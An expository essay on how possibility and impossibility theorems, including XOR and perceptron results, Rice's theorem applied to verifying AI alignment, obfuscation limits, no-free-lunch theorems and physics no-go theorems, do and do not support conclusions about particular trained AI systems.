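# Possibility and Impossibility Theorems as Evidence About Trained AI Systems

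## What do possibility and impossibility results claim?

A possibility result is a theorem that at least one member of a stated class has a stated property, and an impossibility result is a theorem that no member does. For example, Euclid gave a construction with compass and unmarked ruler that bisects any angle, and Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with those tools trisects a 60-degree angle. A theorem's assumptions fix the class it covers, which in both examples is the constructions with compass and unmarked ruler. A method traditionally credited to Archimedes does trisect the angle, but it needs two marks on the ruler, so it falls outside that class and does not contradict Wantzel's theorem.

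Physicists call their impossibility results no-go theorems. The entry *no-go theorem* in nLab, an online wiki for mathematics and physics, notes that such theorems typically depend on assumptions and so often reveal loopholes in common arguments.

People now use both kinds of result as evidence in arguments about artificial intelligence. Engineers build a neural network from many simple units that pass numbers to one another. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that set, for instance, how strongly one unit acts on the next. During training, an automatic procedure, rather than an engineer, adjusts the parameters on examples until the outputs are right or nearly right. People find the resulting long list of numbers hard to interpret, so they turn to theorems about whole classes of networks, which seem to offer a way to know something about a network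 without reading its parameters. Whether a theorem can do this depends on its logical form.

### Two forms, each the denial of the other

Write C for the class and P for the property. The two forms are:

- Impossibility: for every x in C, not P(x).
- Possibility: there is an x in C with P(x).

A member of C that has P, and so makes the possibility statement true, is a witness.

For any class C and property P, the statements "every member of C lacks P" and "some member of C has P" are negations of each other, so exactly one of them is true. If an impossibility theorem and a possibility theorem both have sound proofs, they must therefore differ in their class or their property, however similar their titles are.

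The two forms of claim differ in what it takes to refute them. The law of conservation of energy implies that there is no perpetual motion machine, and a single working machine would refute that claim. A thousand failed designs would not refute the opposite claim, that such a machine exists somewhere, because the next design might work. Only an argument that covers every possible design would refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* similarly notes that someone who fails to see a unicorn in a particular place has not shown that none lives elsewhere.

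The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He asked what separates empirical theories from other kinds of statement, and rejected the popular answer that empirical theories are the ones experience can verify. However many white swans people have seen, the next swan may be black, and one black swan is enough to refute "all swans are white". Popper wrote that universal statements are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements", where singular statements are reports of particular observations. The contradiction refutes the theory by modus tollens: if the theory implies p, and p is false, then the theory is false. Popper called this an asymmetry between verifiability and falsifiability. The asymmetry is reversed for existential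 statements, as the negation rule requires. One sighting verifies "there are black swans", and no list of sightings falsifies it.

Popper was writing about laws of nature, which a new observation could always refute. A theorem's proof, by contrast, covers the whole class in one finite argument, even when the class is infinite, which no series of observations can do. So if a machine appears to do what an impossibility result rules out, and the proof has no mistake in it, either the machine is outside C or what it did is not quite P. Popper worried about a similar move in science, where a defender can always avoid refutation by changing a definition after the fact, and he proposed a method for empirical science that forbids this. In mathematics, people may redefine a class whenever they like, but they then have a different theorem.

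### From a class to one system

Most people who cite a theorem about AI care about a particular system. Call it s. The impossibility form leads to a conclusion about s in one step:

- For every x in C, not P(x).
- s is in C.
- Therefore, not P(s).

The second line is the membership premise. It is not part of the theorem, so checking the proof cannot establish it. Someone has to examine s and show that it satisfies the assumptions that define C. Once they have, the conclusion follows with the certainty of the proof, regardless of who built s or how. By the same reasoning, if s clearly has P, then s is not in C.

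Put the possibility form in the top line and the argument yields nothing:

- There is an x in C with P(x).
- s is in C.
- Therefore... neither P(s) nor not P(s).

Suppose C has two members, a, which has P, and b, which lacks it. The premises that some member of C has P and that s belongs to C are true whether s is a or b, but s has P only if it is a. A larger class doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, since an existence statement can be true when only one member in a billion has P. Knowing that most members have P would help somewhat if s were something like a random draw from C, but "there is" gives no information about how many members have P.

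A possibility result refutes the claim that no member of C can have P, so it rules out arguing that s lacks P merely because s belongs to C. Concluding that s has P requires the further premise that s is the witness or resembles it in whatever respect gives the witness P. For a trained network, that premise depends on reachability, meaning whether an available process, usually training, will arrive at a member of C that has P.

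### One task, two classes

A small example, the exclusive-or (XOR) task, illustrates both forms. Given two inputs, each 0 or 1, the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The simplest candidate is a single threshold unit. It multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ and 0 if it does not. Its parameters are the three numbers w₁, w₂ and θ. The class C is the set of all such units, one for each choice of the three numbers, and P is the property of giving the right answer on all four inputs. (P has a "for all" of its own inside it, and when "for all" and "there exists" mix in one statement their order matters; with four inputs anyone can simply list the cases.)

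| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | What the unit must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The top row requires θ to be zero or more, so 2θ is at least θ, and w₁ + w₂ > θ. But the bottom row requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. No three numbers meet all four conditions, so no single threshold unit computes XOR.

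The proof does not depend on how w₁, w₂ and θ are chosen, so the contradiction applies to a unit whether its values came from training, hand-tuning or random choice. The result concerns expressivity, meaning which functions some setting of the parameters can compute, and a limit on expressivity holds for every method of setting them.

Now enlarge the class. Put two threshold units between the inputs and the output unit. Such in-between units are called hidden, because they neither receive the input from outside nor deliver the answer. Give them these parameters:

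- Hidden unit h₁ is on (outputs 1) when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, that is, when at least one input is 1.
- Hidden unit h₂ is on when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, that is, when both inputs are 1.
- The output unit is on when h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output column matches XOR, so the class of networks with two hidden units includes one that computes it. The witness consists of nine numbers: six weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1) and three thresholds (0.5, 1.5 and 0.5). Setting all nine to zero gives another member of the class with the same wiring, but it outputs 0 for every input and so gets two of the four cases wrong. Someone who knows only that a network has two hidden units therefore cannot tell whether it computes XOR.

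### What Minsky and Papert proved

XOR became famous through Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969), a book of theorems about an early family of pattern-recognising machines. Their perceptron takes a picture, runs a set of yes-or-no tests on it (the "partial predicates"), and answers yes if the weighted sum of the results exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert saw that a theorem about all perceptrons would be empty, because if any test is allowed, a single test can perform the whole task and the weighted sum just passes on its answer. They therefore proved their results about restricted families. In a perceptron of order n, each test depends on at most n points of the picture, and in a diameter-limited perceptron, each test depends only on points within some fixed distance of one another.

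Their introduction contains a short proof that no diameter-limited perceptron can determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. The proof uses four long drawings that differ only at their two ends. The first drawing is in two pieces. A certain change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the drawing in two pieces again. If the drawings are much longer than the fixed distance, no test covers both ends, so the two changes affect separate groups of tests. The weighted sum must be at or below the threshold for the first drawing and above it after either change alone, so each change must increase the sum. Making both changes adds the two increases together, which puts the sum even further above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the drawing as connected. This is the same argument as for XOR, with the two ends of the drawing as the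 two inputs.

The book's definitions also show how much an impossibility result depends on the class it covers. The single threshold unit above is a perceptron of order 1, and it fails at XOR. A perceptron of order 2 can include a test that looks at both points, and it succeeds: x₁ + x₂ − 2 × (1 if both are on, otherwise 0) exceeds 0.5 exactly when one point is on. The network with two hidden units is also a perceptron under Minsky and Papert's definition. It belongs to a family they named after Gamba, in which each test is itself a threshold unit. So the common summary that "perceptrons cannot compute XOR" is true only of the order-1 family, not of perceptrons as the book defines them.

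Many readers drew a far wider conclusion. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, described how people took the book as proof that the neural-network approach was dead, although the serious limits it established applied only to the class of one-layer perceptrons. The university lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* pair each theorem with the belief that grew out of it, for example "bounded-order perceptrons cannot detect connectedness" with "neural networks are useless for vision". These readers overlooked the membership premise in the inference above, since networks with hidden units are not in that class.

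Researchers already knew in 1969 that hidden units help. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough layer of hidden units, with the right connections, can support any mapping from input patterns to outputs. This is a broad possibility result, but the field lacked a way to find the connections. A simple learning rule was guaranteed to succeed on problems that need no hidden units, but there was no equally powerful rule for networks that have them.

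Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), gave a learning rule that worked in practice, now known as backpropagation. They replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. The procedure runs an input forward through the network and compares the output with the desired one. It then passes the error backward, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. On XOR, one run reached a solution after 558 sweeps through the four input patterns. Papert counted this as 2,232 repetitions and asked whether such slow learning should impress anyone. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and reported two failures, both in the version with two hidden units.

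Backpropagation did not overturn the 1969 theorems. Minsky made this point himself in an undated comment posted online under his name, correctly noting that almost all of the book is about whether any set of coefficients would let a given kind of network recognise a given kind of pattern. Training can find only coefficients that exist, and none would let a single threshold unit recognise the patterns that the theorems rule out.

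In the same comment, Minsky also made an impossibility claim without a theorem behind it. He thought it was clear that a network cannot decide whether a picture shows one connected object unless its number of layers grows roughly in proportion to the number of points in the picture, but he added that he had no decent proof. A single construction refutes this claim. The first layer records, for every pair of points, whether both are black and next to each other (or are the same black point). The next two layers work out which pairs are linked by a path of at most two steps, two more extend this to four steps, and every two layers after that double the length again. The last two layers check that every pair of black points is linked. For a picture of 1,000 points, this takes 23 layers of threshold units, far fewer than 1,000. The construction refutes the claim about layers because a counterexample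 only has to exist. However, the network is enormous, with about a billion units in each doubling step, and the construction gives no reason to think that training would find anything like it.

### Proofs that hand over a witness and proofs that do not

Some possibility proofs are constructive, meaning that they give an example of the thing they prove possible. The XOR proof, for instance, gives all nine of the network's numbers, so anyone can enter them into a computer and run the network without training it. Other proofs show that an example exists without identifying it.

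The textbook example is a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, it is such a case. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 squared, which is 2, so that is such a case instead. The proof does not show which of the two holds. Rodion Kuzmin settled that in 1930 by proving that √2 raised to the power √2 is irrational. Constructivist mathematicians do not accept such arguments as proofs of existence because, on their view, deriving a contradiction from "every x lacks P" does not produce an x that has P.

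A proof can also show that an algorithm exists without providing it. In the game of Sylver Coinage, players take turns naming positive whole numbers. No one may name a sum of numbers already named, even if the sum uses a number more than once, and whoever has to name 1 loses. Mathematicians have proved that an algorithm can tell winning opening moves from losing ones, but it needs a finite list of numbers, and nobody knows the list.

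Non-constructive arguments about neural networks typically use an average. Suppose a calculation shows that a thousand networks make an average of 0.4 mistakes each on some list of questions, or 400 mistakes in total. Each imperfect network makes at least one mistake, so at most 400 are imperfect and at least 600 are perfect. The calculation doesn't identify any of the perfect networks, but someone could find them by testing all thousand. Testing every possible setting of a billion parameters is infeasible, so an argument of this type about those settings doesn't provide a network to install or inspect.

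Training occasionally produces the witness before anyone has proved the theorem. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s reads the same in both directions, and found to their surprise that two hidden units always sufficed. In the solution for strings of length six, each hidden unit's weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetric string cancels to zero and leaves both units off. The sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no two different halves give the same total and an asymmetric string never cancels. The two units had the same weights with the signs reversed, so any imbalance turns one of them on. The same design handles strings of any length if the weights keep doubling. Once people had worked out how this one trained network operated, they therefore had a constructive possibility result for every length.

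## What changes when a theorem mixes "for all" and "there exists"?

A quantifier is a phrase such as "for every" or "there is". The forms "no x in C has P" and "some x in C has P" contain one quantifier each, but most theorems about computing contain at least two, because they concern both an algorithm and its inputs. A typical impossibility theorem has the form "for every algorithm there is an input on which it fails", and a typical possibility theorem has the form "there is an algorithm that succeeds on every input". Since both quantifiers occur in both forms, calling a result a possibility or impossibility theorem does not settle which quantifier applies to the thing a reader cares about.

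The order of the quantifiers matters too. Suppose only two algorithms exist, one that answers "yes" to every question and one that answers "no" to every question.

| | Is 7 prime? | Is 8 prime? |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | right | wrong |
| Always "no" | wrong | right |

Each row contains a "wrong", so for every algorithm there is a question on which it fails. But each column contains a "right", so there is no question on which every algorithm fails. A statement that starts with "for every algorithm" allows a different question for each algorithm, while one that starts with "there is a question" makes the much stronger claim that every algorithm fails on the same question.

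"For every algorithm there is an input on which it fails" is the negation of "there is an algorithm that succeeds on every input". The second statement is a worst-case claim, because a single failing input is enough to rule out an algorithm. An impossibility theorem of the first form rules out a universal algorithm, but each input may still have an algorithm that handles it.

Wantzel's theorem has the stronger order, since no construction with compass and unmarked ruler can trisect a 60-degree angle. But it applies only to some angles. The blog post *No-Go Theorems* (2013) points out that the same tools can trisect a right angle, by bisecting the 60-degree angle of an equilateral triangle to get 30 degrees.

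### Rice's theorem and the programs people can verify

Henry Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints a certain word, and not properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts (stops) or runs forever. Let P be the property, and suppose that a program which runs forever on every input lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Let G be any program that has P. To find out whether a program M halts on an input i, we write a new program that runs M on i, discards the result, and then behaves like G. If M halts on i, the new program does what G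 does, so it has P. If M runs forever on i, the new program never reaches G, so it lacks P. A procedure that decided P for every program would therefore decide halting for every program and input, which Turing proved impossible.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume a "judge", a computable function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A verifier would have to determine, for any AI program, whether the judge would approve its output on every input. For any proposed verifier V, they describe a program that runs a copy of V on the program's own code. The program then produces an unacceptable output if V passes it and only acceptable outputs if V fails it, so V is wrong about it either way.

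The awkward program depends on V, and a different verifier may classify it correctly. In fact, for any single program, one of two trivial procedures gives the right answer: the one that always prints "aligned" or the one that always prints "not aligned", just as in the table above. So undecidability in Rice's sense is a fact about a whole class of programs, and it makes no sense to call one particular AI system undecidable. (A given set of axioms can leave a question about a particular program unsettled, but that is a different claim, and it depends on the axioms.)

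People sometimes overlook this distinction when they cite the theorem. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists several corollaries of Rice's theorem, including one that nobody can reliably recognise in advance that a superintelligent system will do harm. It concludes that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. That is correct if a single procedure has to provide the guarantee for every program, but it is too strong for a program that someone wrote with a proof in mind.

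Richard Lipton's blog post *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (2009) gives the simple example of a program whose only loops are "for" loops with fixed bounds, which must halt. Lipton also mentions TERMINATOR, a Microsoft project that had good success determining whether a program could hang the operating system. A tool like this doesn't contradict Rice's theorem if it answers "don't know" on the hard cases.

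### Does it help to require that programs halt?

Melo and colleagues propose to respond to the theorem by building only systems that always halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network, in which numbers pass from layer to layer without looping back, performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If every input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and someone could in principle run the network on each one and give every output to the judge. Alignment with that judge is then decidable. But even a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 bits, which would require more than 10^308 runs, so Melo and colleagues call the problem decidable but intractable.

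They also conclude more generally that guaranteed halting makes other properties of a system decidable, but halting alone is not enough. For any program M that takes no input, we can write a program that, on input n, runs M for n steps and prints "bad" if M has halted by then and "good" otherwise. This program halts on every input. Yet it prints "bad" for some n exactly when M eventually halts, so no procedure can determine, for every program of this kind, whether it ever prints "bad". The argument about neural networks therefore depends on the fixed input length as much as on halting.

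With both restrictions in place, the answer to Rice's theorem is sound. The theorem still holds for programs in general, but the restricted class has a verifier, and the remaining problem is how much computation the verifier needs. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the number of cases to check is closer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000, which is the number of states of a computer with a million bits of memory.

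They also describe a design that needs less computation because it requires no search. The system runs the judge on each output as the network produces it, and replaces any output the judge rejects with a stock output that it accepts. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge on every input, whatever network it contains. They acknowledge that somebody has to write the judge, which is the main difficulty in practice, and that the stock outputs may make the system less useful. If the network failed constantly, the system would return only stock outputs.

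The guarantee can also disappear when engineers put the network inside a larger program. Suppose a language model runs in a loop as an agent, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The judge may have approved each output separately, but this doesn't establish that the whole sequence of actions is acceptable, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would restore decidability by adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They emphasise that this does not make the system aligned, since the verifier will always reach a verdict but may find the system misaligned.

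### One family of programs that defeats every obfuscator

In Rice's theorem the bad case changes with the verifier. An impossibility theorem from cryptography has the opposite order. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs so that they compute the same thing but people cannot make sense of the code. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues studied an ideal called the "virtual black box", in which an attacker can efficiently work out from the rewritten code only what someone could also efficiently work out by just submitting inputs and reading outputs. Their definition has three quantifiers: for every efficient attacker, there must be an efficient simulator with no access to the code such that, for every program, the two do almost equally well.

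They proved that no obfuscator meets this standard for all programs. The main idea already appears in a version with two programs, which uses two randomly chosen secret strings, α and β, each 128 bits long.

- Program C prints β if its input is α, and prints zeros otherwise.
- Program D takes the code of another program, runs it on α, and prints 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the code of both programs can run D on C's code, and D prints 1. Obfuscation cannot prevent this, because the rewritten programs must still compute the same things. If C is replaced with a program that prints only zeros, D prints 0, so a person with the code can tell C from the all-zeros program. A person who can only submit inputs would have to guess a 128-bit secret to notice any difference.

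Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one. Assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, they constructed a family of programs whose original source code anyone can efficiently recover from any program that computes the same function. No obfuscator can protect this family, even if it has unlimited computing time and has to hide only a single bit.

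This is a strong result about obfuscators, but it proves only that there is a family of programs on which they fail. Barak and colleagues called their example "somewhat contrived", and the result leaves open whether a program that a company wants to protect behaves like it. They also showed that, under widely believed assumptions, limiting the obfuscator to computationally simple programs does not avoid the problem, because the family fits into circuits of threshold units with a fixed number of layers.

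They therefore suggested weaker properties, of which indistinguishability obfuscation became the most important. It requires that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient procedure can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy are the same function, so after the two programs are padded to equal size and obfuscated, no efficient procedure should be able to tell which formula the programmer started from. This guarantee covers every program, including the contrived family, but it is weaker because the obfuscated program still reveals any secret that every program computing the same function reveals.

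Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), after attackers had broken many of the candidates other researchers had proposed over the years. In their later survey, *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (2022), they reduced the unproven assumptions to three, all long-studied. The construction is a possibility result with an explicit witness, conditional on those assumptions, but it is far from practical use. An efficient version remains an open problem, and a quantum computer would break the construction. The practical alternatives were in a worse state, since attackers broke all 97 entries in a 2021 contest for heuristic obfuscation methods.

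The possibility result also helped extend the impossibility result beyond the artificial example in the 2001 theorem. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, then a form of the virtual black box in which the attacker may hold some extra information is impossible for every family of pseudorandom functions. These functions are standard tools of cryptography, so results of this kind may apply to ordinary cryptographic programs too.

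### No free lunch, on average

The no-free-lunch theorems about machine learning come in two forms that people often confuse. One form is about averages. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with someone who tries to predict each morning, using only the previous days' results, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method is perfect in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in three others, and is wrong every day in the remaining one.

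For any method, each pattern of hits and misses comes from exactly one history, because the prediction and whether it was right together determine each day's oatmeal. The eight histories therefore produce each of the eight patterns once, so every method has an average error of one half. A method that expects more bad oatmeal after two bad days does no better on average than one that expects the reverse.

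This average gives all eight histories equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nothing justifies the equal weights, and that adopting them amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because each day is then a fair coin toss regardless of what happened before. With different weights, the result can change. Suppose the oatmeal is either tasty on all three days or bad on all three, with equal probability. A method that first guesses "tasty" and then repeats the previous day's result has an average error of 1/6. A method that makes the same first guess but then predicts the opposite of the previous day's result has an average error of 5/6.

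Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real problems resemble uniform draws, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Fewer than one in a million uniformly random strings of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more. But trained networks compressed the labels of standard image collections, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, by far more than would be likely by chance. The averaging theorem is correct, but its weights don't describe the data that people train on. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion about search algorithms. When all problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the values of any function in the set always gives another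 function in the set, and practical problem classes are unlikely to meet this condition.

The other form has no weights on tasks in its conclusion: for every learner, there is a task on which it does badly but another learner does perfectly. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a version by averaging over all possible labellings. A learner that has seen at most half of the possible inputs can only guess about the rest, so its average error is at least one quarter, and some labelling must give an error at least that large. The proof uses the uniform distribution over labellings only to show that a bad task exists, so evidence about real data does not affect whether the theorem holds, though it does affect how much anyone should worry about that task.

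### Who picks the value of each variable?

These cases suggest two questions to ask when someone applies a theorem to a real system. The first is which quantifier governs the variable that stands for the system. The second is whether a designer, nature or an opponent sets each of the other variables.

| Theorem | What "for every" governs | What "there is" governs | Who picks the latter in practice |
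|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | the verifier | a program it misjudges | whoever produces the program |
| Obfuscation | the obfuscator | a family it cannot protect | the owner of the software |
| No free lunch, task form | the learner | a task on which it does badly | usually nature |

In Rice's theorem, an inspection tool falls under "for every" and the program it inspects falls under "there is". An AI model is one such program, so the theorem does not show that anyone will fail to verify that particular model. It does limit a company's inspection tool if the company claims the tool works on all programs.

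How much the limit matters depends on where the programs come from. A designer who wants verification to succeed can choose programs that are easy to verify, while an opponent who can study the verifier will choose ones that are hard to verify. A malware author, for instance, can run a virus scanner on each draft and release the one that passes. The program is then chosen after the scanner, as in "for every scanner there is a program". Training is a less clear case. Ordinary training selects networks for performance on examples and has no particular tendency to produce the one that a verifier misjudges. But if engineers also reward the network for passing the verifier, training will favour any network that passes, including one that should have failed.

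Brcic and Yampolskiy note that safety work looks for worst-case guarantees and models the problem as a game against an ideal adversary. That model is right when somebody is trying to cause the failure, but it can be too pessimistic when nobody is. A reader's comment under Lipton's post gives the example of aircraft. A classic result shows that tolerating one arbitrary fault takes at least four computers exchanging two rounds of messages over three independent channels. Few transport aircraft carry this much redundancy, because engineers judge the worst faults too unlikely to justify it. The commenter adds that nobody can quantify the risk of leaving it out.

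By the same test, an existence claim about a harm deserves different treatment from one about a benefit. If a theorem shows that some parameter setting makes a network safe, the people who want safety still have to find that setting. But an opponent may be the one to find an input that makes a network do damage, once a theorem shows that such an input exists. The opponent can use any search method, needs only one success, and can pass the input on to others.

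Suppose that one input in a trillion triggers a failure, and that a system receives a billion inputs a day. If the inputs arrive like random draws, the failure happens about once every three years, but an opponent who knows a failing input can trigger it on the first attempt.

Reachability still matters for harms. Program C above has an input that makes it reveal its secret, but an attacker who can only submit guesses will in practice never find a random 128-bit string. Likewise, every password-protected account has a string that opens it. A defender can therefore tolerate a bad input if it is hard enough to find, but that is a claim about everything an attacker might do. Lipton's post describes how such claims have failed in cryptography. Johan Håstad showed that when someone sends the same message through many RSA encryption systems, an attacker can recover it without breaking RSA directly.

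## How does one escape an impossibility result?

No one can get exactly what a sound impossibility theorem rules out, but people can often get close by changing the system or asking for a little less. To do this, they need to know everything the theorem depends on, and its stated conditions may be incomplete. In *No-Go Theorems: What Are They Good For?* (2021), the philosopher Radin Dardashti used the history of physics to identify the components of such a theorem.

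On his account, a no-go theorem is a contradiction among these elements:

- a goal, such as a theory that unites two kinds of symmetry;
- physical assumptions, which the derivation uses;
- in some cases, background assumptions, which the derivation does not use but which physicists are unwilling to give up, such as the confirmed predictions of quantum mechanics;
- a mathematical structure that represents the physical assumptions;
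- a framework for the derivation, which may be a physical theory, a simplified model or pure mathematics.

The proof shows that these elements cannot all hold, but not which one to give up. It rules out the goal only if all the other elements are certain, which it cannot establish. Physicists have often given up the goal, understandably, because nobody has achieved it yet and the other elements look like established physics.

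### How supersymmetry avoided the Coleman-Mandula theorem

Dardashti's main case concerns two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries are changes of position, direction or speed that leave the laws of physics the same. Internal symmetries exchange one kind of particle for another. For example, Werner Heisenberg's isospin symmetry of 1932 swaps protons and neutrons, which respond equally to the strong nuclear force.

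In the 1960s physicists wanted a single structure in which the two kinds of symmetry affect each other. One reason was that protons and neutrons have different masses. Their masses would have to be exactly equal if moving a particle and swapping its kind were independent operations, whose order makes no difference. Physicists also wanted to unify particles of different spin (a particle's built-in angular momentum). They had grouped particles of different charge into families, but all the members of a family had the same spin, which belongs to the external symmetries. One scheme united particles of two different spins in a family of 56, but it ignored relativity.

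Attempts at a relativistic version failed, and several no-go theorems followed. In 1965 Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh found that some combinations were mathematically possible, but he rejected them on physical grounds. One needed more than four dimensions of space and time. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published the best-known theorem in 1967. It concerns symmetries of the S-matrix, which describes the outcomes of particle collisions. Under five listed conditions, the two kinds of symmetry can be combined only if neither affects the other. Coleman and Mandula admitted that one condition was "both technical and ugly", but the theorem largely ended the search.

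Within seven years three groups had combined the symmetries anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of them was trying to get around the theorem, and none of their original papers cited it. Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov, for example, wanted to describe the neutrino, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a two-dimensional theory to four dimensions. Without realising it, all three groups had used a more general mathematical structure than the one in the theorem.

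Coleman and Mandula had represented symmetries with Lie algebras. For any two operations A and B, a Lie algebra specifies the difference AB − BA, which measures how much their order matters. A graded Lie algebra also contains operations of another sort, for which it specifies the sum AB + BA. Lie algebras are a special case of graded Lie algebras, and the theorem covers only that special case. The restriction comes from the phrase "symmetry group" in the theorem's opening words. It is not one of the five numbered conditions, and apparently nobody thought of it as an assumption that one might drop. Mathematicians had described graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, so the alternative was available more than ten years before the theorem.

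Supersymmetry is itself a possibility result, since it shows that consistent theories of this kind exist. Experiments have not found the additional particles it predicts, so the escape from the theorem is no evidence that nature is supersymmetric.

### Von Neumann's proof about hidden variables

Physicists misread another no-go theorem for about thirty years. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for most measurement results. A hidden-variable theory would add facts about each particle that settle the results in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no such theory can complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had assumed, without justification, something equivalent to his conclusion. Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron did not know of her objection when they called the proof "rather decisive" in 1963. By then David Bohm had published a working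 hidden-variable theory, so the theorem could not have ruled out all such theories.

John Bell explained the gap in 1966. Von Neumann had assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages. This is true in quantum mechanics, but in a hidden-variable theory each quantity has a definite value, so the assumption requires the values themselves to add up. Consider an electron's spin along two perpendicular axes, in units where each measurement gives +1 or −1. Measuring the sum of these two quantities takes a separate experiment with the magnet at a third angle, and the result is always √2 or −√2. Two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. The assumption therefore excludes every hidden-variable theory, and there was no good reason to impose it on the hidden values.

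Bell later called the proof "foolish". Jeffrey Bub replied in 2010 that Bell had misconstrued von Neumann's claim, and that the argument establishes something important about hidden variables. They disagree mostly about what the theorem implies rather than about the algebra.

### Are no-go theorems really "go theorems"?

Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", because each element that someone might give up is a direction for research. But if people try the alternatives to an assumption and every one fails or has unacceptable consequences, the assumption gains support, and so does the claim that the goal is impossible.

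Later results in both cases fit this. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius proved a counterpart of the Coleman-Mandula theorem for graded Lie algebras. It permits supersymmetry and essentially nothing else, so graded Lie algebras do escape the original theorem, but only narrowly. Bell had proved in 1964 that hidden-variable theories must satisfy certain inequalities if distant measurements cannot influence each other. Quantum mechanics predicts violations of these inequalities, and experiments confirm them. Bohm's theory is consistent with the experiments because it allows distant influence, which many physicists find hard to accept. The claim that all hidden-variable theories are impossible was wrong, but the case against local ones has grown stronger as attempts to escape it have failed.

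Dardashti also makes a weaker, historical argument that because people have got around many no-go theorems, they may get around the current ones too. His list includes only theorems that people did get around, so it cannot show how often this happens. No one has got around the ban on perpetual motion machines, for example, despite a very large number of attempts.

Nobody can be certain which mathematical structure describes the physical world, but a trained network is itself a mathematical object, and its engineers have its exact weights. A theorem about a network is therefore less likely than a theorem about nature to rely on the wrong structure. The problem is more often how the theorem defines the property, because it needs a mathematical definition, and words such as "hallucinate" and "trust" have no agreed one.

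### Four exits and what they cost

For practical purposes there are four ways to avoid an impossibility result.

| Exit | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system | Hidden units allow a network to compute XOR | The simple learning rule loses its guarantee of success |
| Weaken the property | Indistinguishability obfuscation replaces the virtual black box | The rewritten program may still reveal a secret |
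| Restrict the inputs | Compass and unmarked ruler trisect a right angle | Other angles get no answer |
| Add resources | Two marks on the ruler allow the trisection of any angle | Somebody has to make the marks and place them accurately |

The categories overlap, since a marked ruler is also a different system, but they help in finding ways around an impossibility result and in seeing who bears the burden of each. Someone who restricts the inputs, for instance, has to keep all other inputs away from the system or accept that it will refuse them. Adding resources usually means more computation. A 1981 theorem by Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya ruled out simulating neutrinos on a grid of points, and physicists later got around it by giving the grid an extra dimension, which makes the simulation larger.

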